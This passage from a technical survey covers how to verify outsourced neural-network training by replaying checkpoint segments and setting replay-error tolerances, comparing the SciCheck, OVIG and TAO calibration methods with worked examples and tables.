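The growth rate depends heavily on when the difference arises. Kwok and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-20 networks with deterministic software, so two unperturbed copies ended up identical. Changing a single weight in one copy at the start of training was enough to send the two to different solutions, as shown by a loss barrier, which is a rise in the loss along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. The same change had much less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through training.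 After the halfway point, only changes of about 10% of the weights' initial scale produced a barrier.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, found a similar shift in networks trained using stochastic gradient descent with momentum. For VGG-16, an image network, a perturbation of 10⁻⁷ led to a large barrier and many differing predictions if they applied it before about step 2,500, but had little effect after that. For ResNet-20, the shift came between steps 100 and 500.

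A verifier cannot turn these results directly into a tolerance, because two networks with no loss barrier between them can still have measurably different weights. When Kwok and colleagues tracked the distance between weights, it did not grow exponentially over the whole of training, and the curves for small and large perturbations nearly coincided. A short burst of amplification followed by slower growth would fit this pattern, but they do not establish the cause. The exponential formula is therefore best suited to short segments, and extrapolating it over a whole run would greatly overstate the distance.

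Fine-tuning usually amplifies differences less than training from scratch, though how much less varies. Chang and colleagues gave one of their base models the same safety training twice, with the same seeds. The two results were 6.4 units apart, about 19% of the 34.3-unit difference produced by changing the seed. In another test, which repeated only the final stage of this training, the figure was about 55%. Kwok and colleagues found that fine-tuning the language models BERT and OLMo-1B was sometimes more sensitive when it started from a later pretraining checkpoint.

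Reinforcement learning gives runs another way to diverge, because the model generates the text that it then trains on. A rounding error that changes one token also changes the next batch of data, while the formula above assumes that both runs use the same batch. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) isolates such an effect in an experiment that kept the seed and the overall batch the same but changed how the program divided each batch into smaller pieces to fit in memory. The gradient was mathematically identical and only the order of the floating-point operations differed, yet training took a different course. Repeating the run with the division unchanged gave bit-identical results in all five attempts. For this kind of training, the verifier needs the trainer's recorded text as an input to the replay.

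### Segment length and tolerance

The gap matters to the verifier as a fraction of segment displacement. If the weights move steadily in one direction, displacement grows in proportion to the number of steps. The gap grows more slowly than that in the random-walk regime, so a longer segment makes the relative divergence smaller. In the expanding regime, a longer segment makes it larger. If the error grows by a factor of 1.01 per step, going from 500 to 1,000 steps makes it about 145 times larger, while displacement only doubles. The tolerance then has to be about 70 times higher to accept the same honest trainer.

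The segment must also end well before the gap between the original run and its replay levels off. Jia and colleagues require the largest honest replay error to be far below the distance between two independently trained models. If the error approaches that distance, an honest replay can look like an unrelated training run, and no tolerance can separate the two. Repeated training steps also amplify an undeclared change made early in a segment, but this doesn't help the verifier once honest replays have drifted just as far.

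Segment length doesn't determine the tolerance by itself, so the verifier has to measure how errors grow on the model and settings in question. Nguyen and colleagues set each tolerance at ten times the worst error in a verifier's own replays. The tolerances for their small image network therefore imply worst errors between 0.5% and 8.4% of displacement, all with 50-step segments and Adam. Jia and colleagues found that errors for ResNet-20 were still well below the distance between independent models with segments of about one epoch, or 390 steps.

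Shorter segments keep the gap small but require more checkpoints. A model with 1 billion weights needs about 12 gigabytes per checkpoint if the trainer stores the weights and Adam's two averages in 32-bit precision. For a run of 69,369 steps, the storage would be:

- about 830 terabytes with a checkpoint at every step;
- about 8.3 terabytes with one every 100 steps;
- about 0.34 terabytes with one every 2,500 steps.

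Nguyen and colleagues reduced storage 5- to 17-fold by using epoch-by-epoch commitments, which let the trainer delete the checkpoints not selected in each epoch. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that comparing weights at every step would take over 140 times as much storage as their method, which records rounding decisions so that the replay matches exactly.

A verifier can use the same amount of computing to replay one segment of 1,000 steps or 20 segments of 50. If a tenth of the segments are fake and every fake fails on replay, the verifier catches the trainer 10% of the time with the single long segment and about 88% of the time with the 20 short ones. Shorter segments do require the trainer to send more checkpoints. Because sensitivity is highest early in training, the parties can limit the extra storage by agreeing on short segments at the start and longer ones later, with a separate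 tolerance for each phase.

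## Measuring the difference and setting a single threshold

After replaying a segment, the verifier has two sets of weights, each with up to billions of numbers, and must reduce the difference between them to one number to compare with the tolerance. How it calculates that number matters as much as the tolerance. A distance of 0.01 can mean a near-perfect replay for one model and, for another, that the segment's training was skipped entirely.

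### Plain distance

The simplest measure is the Euclidean distance. If V stands for the replayed weights and W for the reported ones, the distance is

‖V − W‖ = √((V₁ − W₁)² + (V₂ − W₂)² + …)

with one term for every weight. The verifier accepts the segment if this distance is at most some fixed number. Jia and colleagues wrote their acceptance rule in this form, though they allowed other distances as well.

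To find out how large the distance is for honest training, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, trained four small networks at a learning rate of 0.01. They saved the weights after every step, replayed each step ten times and kept the largest distance. In fp32, no distance was above about 10⁻⁶. Training that did part of its arithmetic in a 16-bit format gave larger ones:

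| Network | Weights | Largest distance with fp16 | Largest distance with bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, tabular data | 1,601 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 61,706 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Transformer, film reviews | 657,758 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | not reported |
| VGGmini, small photos | 5,742,986 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The distance also depended on the GPU. For LeNet in fp32, the largest distance was about 10⁻⁸ when both parties used the same GPU model and about 10⁻⁷ when one used an RTX 4090 and the other a Tesla V100. With deterministic settings, replays on the same GPU model matched exactly, but the distance between the RTX 4090 and V100 runs rose to 10⁻⁶. A verifier who set the tolerance to the 10⁻⁸ measured on an RTX 4090 would therefore reject an honest trainer who used a V100.

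The largest of these honest distances is about 60,000 times the smallest, even though all of them come from single steps of small networks at one learning rate. A tolerance that suits VGGmini in bfloat16 would be too loose to be useful for LeNet in fp32.

In principle, the distance also grows with the size of the model. If rounding shifts every weight by 10⁻⁶, the distance is 0.001 for a million weights and about 0.03 for a billion. Dividing by the square root of the number of weights would correct for this, but Suliman and colleagues found no link between size and distance. In bfloat16, their network with 1,601 weights had almost twice the distance of the one with 61,706. Differences in architecture and data apparently mattered more than size in the range they tested, so correcting for size alone would not make a tolerance transferable between models.

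A more serious problem is that a fixed tolerance doesn't adjust to the learning rate. A lower rate shrinks both the numerical noise from the gradient and the distance that the weights move. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01, and the weights move by 2 over an early segment but by only 0.008 over a late one. In the late segment, a trainer can skip the training, submit the starting weights as the result, and pass, because the distance of 0.008 is within the tolerance.

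A tolerance is incomplete unless it names the distance it uses, so the verifier also has to choose one. In a model with a million weights, changing one weight by 0.02 gives a Euclidean distance of 0.02, and so does changing every weight by 0.00002. The sum of absolute differences (the ℓ₁ distance) is 0.02 in the first case and 20 in the second. The largest difference in any one weight (the ℓ∞ distance) is 0.02 in the first case and 0.00002 in the second, so the ℓ∞ distance is better for detecting a change that a trainer has concentrated in a few weights.

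### Dividing by the distance between unrelated models

The percentages that Jia and colleagues gave for replay error use the distance between two independently trained models as a yardstick. Both models have the same architecture and data but different starting weights and batch orders. With d_ref for this reference distance, the normalized error is

(largest replay error over all segments) / d_ref

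They measured this for two image networks, the second much deeper than the first. The last measure in the table, cosine distance, is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights, so it ignores their overall size.

| Distance | d_ref, ResNet-20 | d_ref, ResNet-50 | Error of full-run replay, ResNet-20 | Error of full-run replay, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ | 27,205 | 189,093 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
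| Euclidean | 71.4 | 58.2 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| ℓ∞ | 2.68 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Cosine | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.38 |

The larger network has a larger reference distance than the smaller network by the ℓ₁ measure, but a smaller one by the Euclidean measure. The normalized errors are easier to compare, but they still depend on the measure, ranging from 0.38 to 0.90 for the same failed replay of ResNet-50.

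The tolerance then has to lie between the largest honest error and d_ref. For ResNet-20 with one-step segments, the largest honest error is about 0.1% of d_ref, so the tolerance can be a Euclidean distance anywhere from about 0.07 to 71. This range is far too wide to determine a threshold, and its upper part is unsafe. Jia and colleagues also tested a forgery that starts from a model's final weights and solves backward for weights that could have led to them. The forged steps had errors of 4.8% of d_ref for ResNet-20 and 1.6% for ResNet-50, well above the honest errors of 0.1% and 0.2%, but a verifier using a tolerance of 10% of d_ref would have accepted both forgeries.

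They suggest the average size of a few gradient updates as a more specific tolerance. With one-step segments, a trainer could still skip any step whose update would have been smaller than average. But unlike the reference distance d_ref, this tolerance is tied to how far training moves the weights. Because d_ref is measured between two finished runs, it stays the same when the learning rate falls, so the trainer in the earlier example could still skip a late segment. Measuring d_ref also requires two complete training runs, which is practical for a small image network but not for a large language model.

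### Dividing by how far the weights moved

Choi and colleagues compare the replay error with the segment displacement instead. Let W₀ be the checkpoint at the start of the segment. The replay and the report each give a displacement, ‖V − W₀‖ and ‖W − W₀‖, and the divergence is the distance between the end points divided by the average of the two:

divergence = ‖V − W‖ / [(‖V − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖) / 2]

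Suppose the replayed and reported weights end 0.03 apart, after moving 2.00 in the replay and 2.02 according to the trainer's report. The average displacement is 2.01, so the divergence is 0.03 / 2.01, or about 0.015, which means the gap is about 1.5% of the average distance moved.

This ratio removes much of the dependence on model size and learning rate. Multiplying every weight by the same constant leaves it unchanged, and the learning rate cancels out in a single step of plain gradient descent. The ratio also solves the problem of the idle trainer, who reports the starting weights as the end point. The divergence is then 2, the largest possible value, whether the weights should have moved by 2 or by 0.008.

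Nguyen and colleagues divide by the replayed displacement alone, ‖V − W₀‖. For honest segments the two displacements are almost equal, so both formulas give nearly the same result. They differ when the report is far off, as these worked cases show:

| What the trainer reports | Divided by the average displacement | Divided by the replayed displacement |
|---|---|---|
| The honest segment above | 0.015 | 0.015 |
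| Half the correct movement | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Twice the correct movement | 0.67 | 1 |
| No movement | 2 | 1 |
| Movement of the right length at a right angle to the correct one | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 50 times the correct movement | 1.92 | 49 |

With a tolerance of 0.6, the first formula would reject the trainer who did half the movement, but the second would accept them. As a safeguard, both formulas include the replayed displacement in the divisor. If the verifier divided by the reported displacement alone, the trainer could shrink the divergence by reporting a larger displacement. A report of 50 times the correct displacement would give a divergence of only 0.98.

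Choi and colleagues also take into account that replays vary. They call a segment (ε, δ)-reproducible if

Pr(divergence < ε) > 1 − δ

where the probability covers the random effects of the hardware. Here ε is the tolerance. The δ is a probability, unlike the δ of Jia and colleagues, which is a distance. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, more than 95% of replays of the segment must land within 2% of the reported weights, relative to displacement. The example segment meets the 2% limit in its one replay, but a single replay cannot establish the 95%.

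Establishing such a probability takes many replays. If 5% of honest replays exceeded the tolerance, 59 in a row would all pass less than 5% of the time. The verifier therefore needs 59 passes without a failure to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 5%, and 299 to be equally sure it is below 1%. The probability also applies only to a particular set of machines. Replays on one GPU model give no estimate of how often an honest trainer using a different GPU model would exceed the tolerance.

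The definition does not fix the value of ε, and Choi and colleagues leave the best way to set it to future work.

Any measure that pools all the weights can miss changes to small parts of a network. Suppose one layer accounts for 1% of the segment displacement. If the trainer leaves that layer untrained and everything else matches, the divergence is about 0.01, and the segment passes with a tolerance of 0.015. Computing the divergence for each layer separately would reveal the change, because that layer would score the maximum of 2. But the verifier would then need a tolerance for each layer, and layers that barely move would have noisier ratios.

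### Ten times the worst honest error

SciCheck, the framework of Nguyen and colleagues, includes a complete recipe for setting ε. The verifier trains a reference model under the same published settings as the trainer and replays segments of that run. The tolerance is

tolerance = max(10 × largest honest divergence, 0.0001)

The factor of 10 is a safety margin. The floor of 0.0001 keeps the tolerance above zero when the verifier's own replays match exactly. Otherwise, the smallest rounding difference on the trainer's side would lead to a rejection. To check a submitted run, the verifier replays 10 random segments of 50 steps and accepts the run only if all 10 divergences are below the tolerance. A separate test compares statistics of the gradients in the two runs.

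The tests used three kinds of network with about 100,000 to 500,000 weights: a simple classifier for particle-physics data, a convolutional network that tells cats from dogs, and an autoencoder, which learns to compress and restore images of digits. Using three sizes and three random seeds for each kind gave 27 verifiers. Each verifier judged 15 honest runs and 45 dishonest ones. Some dishonest trainers flipped the signs of part of the gradient, others corrupted part of the training data, and others stopped early and invented the rest of the record.

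SciCheck rejected no honest runs for two of the three networks, the particle classifier and the autoencoder. For the convolutional network, it rejected 4.4% of honest runs, including the 3% that failed the replay check. It caught every run with flipped gradients or corrupted data, because those changes affect every step and so every segment drawn.

Runs with an invented ending were harder to catch, since the verifier has to draw one of the fake segments. The results roughly matched the sampling bound, a chance of at least 1 − (1 − s)^k of catching the trainer with k draws when a share s is fake:

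| Share of the run invented | Highest expected share passing with 10 draws | Measured share passing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31% to 49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2% to 4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% is for the convolutional network, where 22 of 45 such runs passed. In 21 of those 22, none of the 10 draws picked an invented segment, mostly through bad luck. The other was the run that passed with 35 of a segment's 50 steps computed, when the divergence was 0.58 and the tolerance 0.65.

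The bound assumes that every fake segment fails when the verifier replays it. A segment with no work done fails whenever the tolerance is below 1, because an end point that never moved has a divergence of exactly 1 by this formula. Whether a segment with part of the work done fails depends on the tolerance and on the path of the weights. Skipping the last 15 of 50 steps gives a divergence of 15/50, or 0.30, if the weights move in a straight line at constant speed, and the square root of that, 0.55, if they move in a random walk. The measured divergence of 0.58 is close to the random-walk value, although it is only one case. The table shows how many of the last steps a trainer could skip at three of the tolerances discussed for the convolutional network.

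| Tolerance | Steps skipped, straight path | Steps skipped, random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| 0.65 | 32 of 50 | 21 of 50 |
| 0.84 | 41 of 50 | 35 of 50 |

The same method produced all three tolerances, using the same kind of network, data and settings. But whether a trainer could skip most of a segment or almost none of it depended on the verifier.

The highest tolerance, 0.84, also nearly made the check worthless. If the verifier's worst honest divergence had been 0.1 instead of 0.084, the tolerance would have been 1, and a slightly higher tolerance would have let a trainer pass without computing any of the segment. With a margin of 10, the recipe works only if honest replays diverge by well under 10% of the displacement. A verifier who measures a larger divergence has to shorten the segments or remove the source of the noise.

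### Why a maximum is unstable

A maximum depends on the single most extreme measurement, so with few replays it depends largely on whether a rare large divergence happens to be among them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of honest segments have a divergence of 0.004 and 10% have one of 0.06, perhaps because an operation occasionally runs in a different order. A verifier who replays 10 segments has a 35% chance of seeing only the small divergences.

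- In the first case the tolerance is 0.04. Every large honest error now exceeds it, so an audit with 10 draws rejects 65% of honest trainers.
- In the second case the tolerance is 0.6. The verifier rejects no honest trainers, but accepts a segment with a divergence of 0.58.

Two careful verifiers can thus follow the same rule and set tolerances that differ by a factor of 15. With 50 replays, the chance of missing the large errors falls to 0.5%, and nearly every verifier sets the tolerance at 0.6. The tolerance is then consistent across verifiers but much too loose, because the margin multiplies an error that was already the worst case. A verifier with that many measurements could use a smaller margin.

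A verifier that uses the largest calibration error as its threshold, with no added margin, needs many calibration replays to keep false alarms rare. If it makes n calibration replays and k audit replays, all with the same kind of noise, the largest of the n + k errors is equally likely to come from any replay. The chance that an honest audit exceeds the threshold is therefore k / (n + k). With 10 replays of each kind, that chance is 50%. To reduce it to 1% for an audit of 10 segments, the verifier needs 990 calibration replays.

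Using a margin of 10 takes less compute than running those replays, but how well it protects against false rejections depends on how common large errors are. If an honest trainer's errors never exceed twice their typical size, a margin of 2 is enough, and raising it to 10 only helps dishonest trainers. If errors ten times as large are only ten times as rare, a margin of 10 lowers the chance of a false rejection from 50% to about 9%, which is still high. The verifier cannot determine which case applies from a handful of replays.

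The experiments with the convolutional network give direct evidence of this instability. At the middle size, the replay check rejected 3 of 45 honest runs. Nguyen and colleagues then trained the same honest runs again with the same seeds and gave them to verifiers with new reference runs. The replay check rejected none in either repetition, even though the verifiers in one of them still had only 30% of the trainer's data. Three rejections are a small sample, but the most likely cause is that the tolerance came from a reference run with unusually low noise. Replaying more segments of that run might not have helped, since its noise could have been low throughout. Nguyen and colleagues propose calibrating on several reference runs, but each one takes a long time. With a single reference run, verification already took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model again, while the 10 replays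 took less than 1.5 seconds.

A language-model experiment shows the same weakness with a different measure. Chang and colleagues tried to repeat a released training run of a model with 150 million weights. They set a 1% tolerance for perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, based on the spread between two published evaluations of one checkpoint. Their honest rerun differed from the published values by up to 4.7% during training and 2.0% at the end. They then trained a second run with the same seed, code and settings as the first. Over the first 7,500 steps, the largest difference between the two runs was between 2.6% and 15.6%, depending on the step.

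The 1% came from evaluating the same weights twice, so it included none of the variation that arises in training. Even a tenfold margin would not have covered the largest difference. These percentages measure differences in predictions after thousands of steps, so they do not apply to differences in weights after a short segment. A verifier can still make the same mistake when setting a threshold for weights, because calibration only accounts for the kinds of variation present in the calibration replays.

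Hardware variation is the kind most commonly left out of calibration. In the measurements of Suliman and colleagues, deterministic replays on one GPU model had an error of zero, so a threshold of ten times that error would also be zero. Across two GPU models the error was 10⁻⁶, so only a floor on the threshold would have prevented an honest trainer from being rejected. The remedy is to calibrate on several kinds of hardware, as Su and colleagues do with profiles of gradient differences.

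### Testing the tolerance with a known fault

A verifier can test whether a tolerance is too loose before using it. *Plumbline* (2026), which describes a set of checks for training large language models, sets its limits from measured noise and then tests them. Where a limit could hide a fault, the check puts that fault into a copy of its own input and passes only if it detects the fault. A check that cannot complete its comparison counts as inconclusive, never as a pass. Values that rounding does not affect, such as batch order, must match exactly.

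The same test would have shown that the tolerance of 0.65 was too loose. The verifier already has an honest reference run, so it can take one of its own segments, present the weights after step 35 as the result of step 50, and compute the divergence. If the divergence is around 0.58, a tolerance of 0.65 would not catch a trainer who skips 30% of a segment. The verifier can then calibrate again or report that the audit cannot detect such a change. The test requires at most one more replay. It covers only the faults that the verifier thinks of trying, so passing it does not rule out a subtler change designed to stay within the tolerance.

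## Calibrating thresholds from honest replays on many devices

OVIG, Su and colleagues' protocol for outsourced fine-tuning, is the most developed method for calibrating a tolerance across many kinds of GPU. It sets its limits above the largest differences observed in honest replays. The verifier checks 46 numbers that describe the difference between two gradients, rather than a single distance between two sets of weights.

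### How OVIG sets its limits

Calibration takes place before the trainer starts. The client can do it or ask a third party with access to several kinds of GPU. The steps are:

1. Train the model honestly for a few segments (five, for example) and save the checkpoints at both ends of each one.
2. Replay each segment on every GPU in the set. Each replay ends at weights V, slightly different from the saved weights W.
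3. On the same GPU, compute two gradients on the same batch, one at V and one at W.
4. For each weight in the network, take the absolute difference between its two gradient values and keep the largest one found over all segments and GPUs. Do the same for the relative difference, which is the absolute difference divided by the larger of the two values, ignoring signs.
5. Sort the absolute differences of all the weights and read off 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th. Half of the weights have a difference at or below the 50th percentile, and the 100th percentile is the largest difference of all. This list is a percentile profile. The relative differences give a second profile.
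6. Multiply every number in both profiles by a safety factor of 3.

To audit a segment, the verifier replays it, computes the gradients at its own end point and at the trainer's, and builds the same two profiles. The segment passes only if all 46 numbers are within their limits. The verifier computes both gradients on the same GPU with the same batch, so any difference between them comes from the weights.

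The verifier can save time by sampling weights. For a layer with 24.9 million weights, Su and colleagues took 7.3 seconds per step to compute a profile from all the weights and 0.035 seconds from a random sample of 200,000. They calculate with 99% confidence that the sampled percentiles are within half a percentile point of the true ones. The sample depends on the trainer's commitment, so the trainer cannot know in advance which weights the verifier will check. But the sample includes less than 1% of the weights, so if a large difference affected only ten of the layer's weights, the sample would include at least one of those ten about 8% of the time.

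### A worked example with ten weights

Suppose a model has ten weights, and the calibration consists of one segment replayed on two GPUs. The table gives the absolute gradient differences in millionths.

| Weight | GPU A | GPU B | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
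| 9 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

In order, the values in the last column are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 20. With ten values, the 10th percentile is the smallest, the 50th is the fifth smallest, and so on. A profile with four percentiles gives these limits:

| Percentile | 10th | 50th | 90th | 100th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1 | 3 | 6 | 20 |
| Limit after the safety factor | 3 | 9 | 18 | 60 |

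A verifier who used a single norm would instead take the square root of the sum of squares. This is 12.2 for GPU A and 22 for GPU B, so the limit with the same safety factor would be 66. Here is how the two methods judge four segments:

| Differences in the audited segment | Norm (limit 66) | Profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 24 | 26.1, passes | passes |
| 12 for every weight | 37.9, passes | fails at the 10th and 50th percentiles |
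| 40 for two weights, 0 for the rest | 56.6, passes | fails at the 90th percentile |
| 55 for one weight, 0 for the rest | 55, passes | passes |

The first row is an honest replay. Its largest difference, 24, is higher than any in the calibration, and only the safety factor prevents a false rejection. In the second row the typical difference is too large, and in the third too many weights have large differences. The norm combines all the differences into one number, so it doesn't distinguish these two patterns from honest noise.

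The last row shows a gap in the method. A profile does not record which weight each difference came from. Weight 4 never differed by more than 1 during calibration, but a difference of 55 in weight 4 passes because weight 7 determined the top limit.

Taking each weight's largest difference across replays before computing the percentiles also loosens the limits. The 50th percentile is 2 on each GPU, but 3 after combining their results. With more replays, more weights will have had at least one unusually large difference, so the limits tend to rise.

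The relative profile helps with weights whose gradients are tiny, where even a large proportional change is small in absolute terms. However, its upper end can become useless because this formula never gives a relative difference above 2. If the honest profile reaches 0.67 at some percentile, tripling it gives a limit that no segment can exceed.

### Why gradients instead of weights

The gradient difference depends on the weight difference as follows:

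g(V) − g(W) = H̄ · (V − W)

Here H̄ is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's curvature, averaged along the straight line from W to V. In a direction with curvature h, a weight difference of size r produces a gradient difference of size |h| · r. If r is 0.001, the gradient difference is 0.1 where the curvature is 100 and 0.00001 where it is 0.01. Comparing gradients therefore emphasizes weight differences in directions where the loss curves sharply.

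The disadvantage is that the verifier cannot detect even a large weight difference in a direction with no curvature, because such a difference leaves the gradient unchanged. The curvature also depends on the batch, so a change that affects the model's behavior only on inputs unlike those in the batch may hardly alter the gradient. Su and colleagues therefore claim to detect only "gradient-visible" deviations.

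They also argue that gradients are better because clipping and scaling can shrink an undeclared change before it reaches the weights. This argument is weaker because the verifier computes both gradients from the weights at the end of the segment, so neither gradient will reflect a change that the update has already erased.

### How often honest segments fail

The calibration set had ten GPU models, from NVIDIA's small L4 to its A100 and RTX 5090, plus AMD's MI300X. Su and colleagues fine-tuned two language models (Qwen3-4B and BERT-large), an image classifier and an image generator. They calibrated the limits on the first 100 steps of fine-tuning and tested them on the next 3,000, without the safety factor.

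| Model and data | Part of the network checked | Steps above the absolute limits | Steps above the relative limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, instructions (four setups) | one matrix in the last layer | 0% to 0.133% | 0.033% to 0.4% |
| BERT-large, news articles | last layer | 0% | 0.167% |
| ResNet-152, small photos | three convolutions | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, captioned photos | one attention matrix | 0.033% | 0.433% |

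The highest rate, 0.433%, is 13 steps out of 3,000. A step fails if it exceeds either profile, so the combined rate for Stable Diffusion could be slightly higher, at most 0.466%.

These rates are lower than expected from a maximum over 100 steps. If all steps had the same kind of noise, a new step would exceed the largest of 100 earlier ones about 1% of the time. The rates are probably lower because gradient differences shrank after the early steps used for calibration, and because taking the largest value for each weight separately loosened the limits.

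The limits were also stable with one-step segments. Limits from 100 steps were within 7.3% of those from the longest calibration, and usually much closer. Longer segments gave less stable limits. For Qwen3-4B with ten segments of 200 steps, leaving out one segment lowered part of the relative profile by 83%. Even with a safety factor of 3, the limit there would be only about half of what honest training had produced (3 × 0.17 = 0.51). That segment was probably an early one, so the safety factor does not make it safe to skip the start of training during calibration.

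OVIG's factor of 3 is much smaller than the tenfold margin that Nguyen and colleagues add to the largest error in a verifier's own honest segments. OVIG can use a smaller factor because its calibration already includes differences between GPUs, whereas anyone calibrating from single-machine replays has to guess how much margin those differences require.

### Reusing the limits with other data and hardware

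Recalibrating for every job would take a lot of compute, so Su and colleagues tested whether limits from one setup work in another. They used Qwen3-4B with LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights. They derived each set of limits, including the safety factor, from 100 honest one-step segments and then applied it to 1,000 honest segments from another setup.

| What differed from the calibration | Honest segments rejected, out of 1,000 |
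|---|---|
| Range of layers fine-tuned | 0 or 1 |
| Maximum length of the input text | 0 or 1 |
| Verifier's GPU (L4, RTX 4090 or RTX PRO 4500) | 0 |
| Data: limits from general instructions, applied to mathematics | 0 |
| Data: limits from mathematics, applied to general instructions | 11 |

Changing the data had the largest effect, but only in one direction. The highest false rejection rate, 1.1% per segment, would lead a verifier to reject about 24% of honest trainers in an audit of 25 segments. Su and colleagues use an audit of that size in their cost example, with 2,000 steps per segment. They assume a false rejection rate of 0.5% for the whole audit, which requires a rate of about 0.02% per segment. To show that the rate is that low, a verifier would need to replay about 15,000 honest segments without a false rejection. Replaying 1,000 without one only shows that the rate is probably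 below 0.3%.

The results for other GPUs are encouraging but cover a narrow range of conditions. All three verifier GPUs were NVIDIA models, and every segment was a single step of plain stochastic gradient descent without momentum, so differences could not grow over multiple steps or be amplified by optimizer state.

### Undeclared changes that exceed the limits

In another test, Su and colleagues altered 200 of 1,000 segments, with lengths from 1 to 4,000 steps. The verifier rejected all the altered segments and none of the honest ones. The table shows how far the gradient differences typically exceeded the absolute limits for one-step segments.

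| Undeclared change | Typical difference, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|
| Leaving out a tenth of each batch | 1,300 to 180,000 |
| Reusing an old gradient | 8,300 to 2.4 million |
| Computing in fp16 instead of fp32 | 2,200 to 22,000 |
| Altering the input data | 720 to 12,000 |

The figures for fp16 are about what we would expect from the number formats. An fp16 number has 13 fewer bits of precision than an fp32 number, so its rounding errors are 2¹³, or about 8,200, times larger.

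By the same reasoning, the margins would probably be much smaller for a model trained in bfloat16, as many large models are. Rounding errors in bfloat16 are about 65,000 times as large as in fp32. If the differences in honest replays grew by that factor, 13 of the 16 combinations of model and undeclared change would no longer exceed the limits on average. The real increase would probably be smaller, since programs usually keep long sums in fp32, but margins measured in fp32 don't establish what a verifier could detect in bfloat16.

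A harder test assumed that the trainer knew the limits and stayed within them. The trainer tried to make the model change its answer on 100 chosen examples. These were examples that the model had answered correctly by the narrowest margins, so their answers were the easiest to change. For comparison, Su and colleagues also tested a plain limit on the Euclidean distance between weights, equal to the largest honest distance. With this limit, the trainer succeeded on the following share of examples:

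| Steps per segment | BERT-large | Qwen3-4B | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 400 | 11% | 31% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

The trainer did not succeed at any segment length with the gradient profiles. The distance limit had no safety factor, so an overly generous margin doesn't explain its poor results. Honest replays end further apart after longer segments, which raises the limit, and a trainer can put all the permitted distance into the few directions that change the chosen answers. Even for one-step segments of Qwen3-4B, where neither method let the trainer succeed, the distance limit allowed about 90 times as much movement toward the wrong answer as the gradient profiles did.

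This is good evidence that profiles work better than a single weight distance, at least for these models. With no successes in 100 attempts, the true success rate could still be up to 3%. OVIG also replaced weights with gradients and a norm with a profile at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show which change matters more.

### Where OVIG's evidence stops

OVIG is a protocol for fine-tuning selected parts of a model. In the Qwen3-4B tests, the checked matrix held at most 24.9 million of the model's 4 billion weights. In another test with about 1 billion trainable weights, honest replays stayed within the limits. The verifier can check the frozen weights for an exact match, so it needs a tolerance only for the rest. In pretraining, every weight changes, and the early phase is much more sensitive to small differences than fine-tuning usually is. Limits from fine-tuning are therefore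 weak evidence about whether the method works for pretraining.

Another gap is that the protocol requires the trainer's optimizer state to be consistent with the replayed one but does not specify how close the two must be. Su and colleagues also exclude attacks on this state. With Adam, two checkpoints can have the same weights, and so the same gradients, but different running averages, and the gradient profiles would not reveal that difference. A verifier would need a separate tolerance for the averages, calibrated in the same way.

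A committee with an odd number of members replays the segments and votes, and the protocol assumes that most members are honest. It also assumes an honest majority during calibration, because an overly loose limit would help a dishonest trainer.

Su and colleagues report that verification with OVIG adds 14.3% to the computation of a million-step run when segments are 2,000 steps long and 5% of them are audited. This figure excludes calibration. Calibrating with five such segments on ten GPUs would take 10,000 steps of training and 100,000 steps of replay, which together equal 11% of the run. For a single job, calibration could therefore take nearly as much computation as the audit. Reusing the limits would spread this computation over many jobs, but the limits may stop being valid after a substantial change to the model, training settings, software or hardware.

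### Limits for single operations

When a segment fails, the verifier knows that something differed, but not where. TAO, Yao and colleagues' protocol for checking a neural network's computation, locates the disagreement by setting limits for every operation. An operation is one step of the calculation, such as a matrix multiplication, and the tested models had between 1,000 and 5,000 of them.

To calibrate its thresholds, TAO ran each model on 50 inputs and four NVIDIA GPUs. For every operation, input and pair of GPUs, it computed percentiles of the absolute and relative differences between the outputs. It then kept the highest value at each percentile and multiplied it by 3. Unlike OVIG, TAO takes the percentiles before the maximum. It does this because the size of an operation's output can change with the input, so there is no fixed list of elements to track. In the ten-weight example, this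 order would give a 50th percentile of 2 instead of 3.

When someone disputes a result, the provider divides the calculation into parts and commits to the values that pass between them. The challenger finds the first part whose output is outside the limits, and they repeat this on that part until one operation remains. With two parts per round, this took 11 to 13 rounds. Both sides agree on the remaining operation's inputs, so errors from earlier operations no longer matter. In tests on 1,000 honest inputs, the procedure led to no disputes.

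Yao and colleagues tested TAO only on inference and only sketch how to extend it to training. The parties would first find the earliest training step on which they disagree, then search within that step for the operation where the disagreement begins. Percentile profiles and the safety factor carry over directly, and OVIG uses both. Checking one operation from agreed inputs would also prevent differences from growing over many steps. But the verifier would need limits for the operations that compute gradients and update the weights, and the trainer would have to reproduce the intermediate values exactly when a dispute arises.

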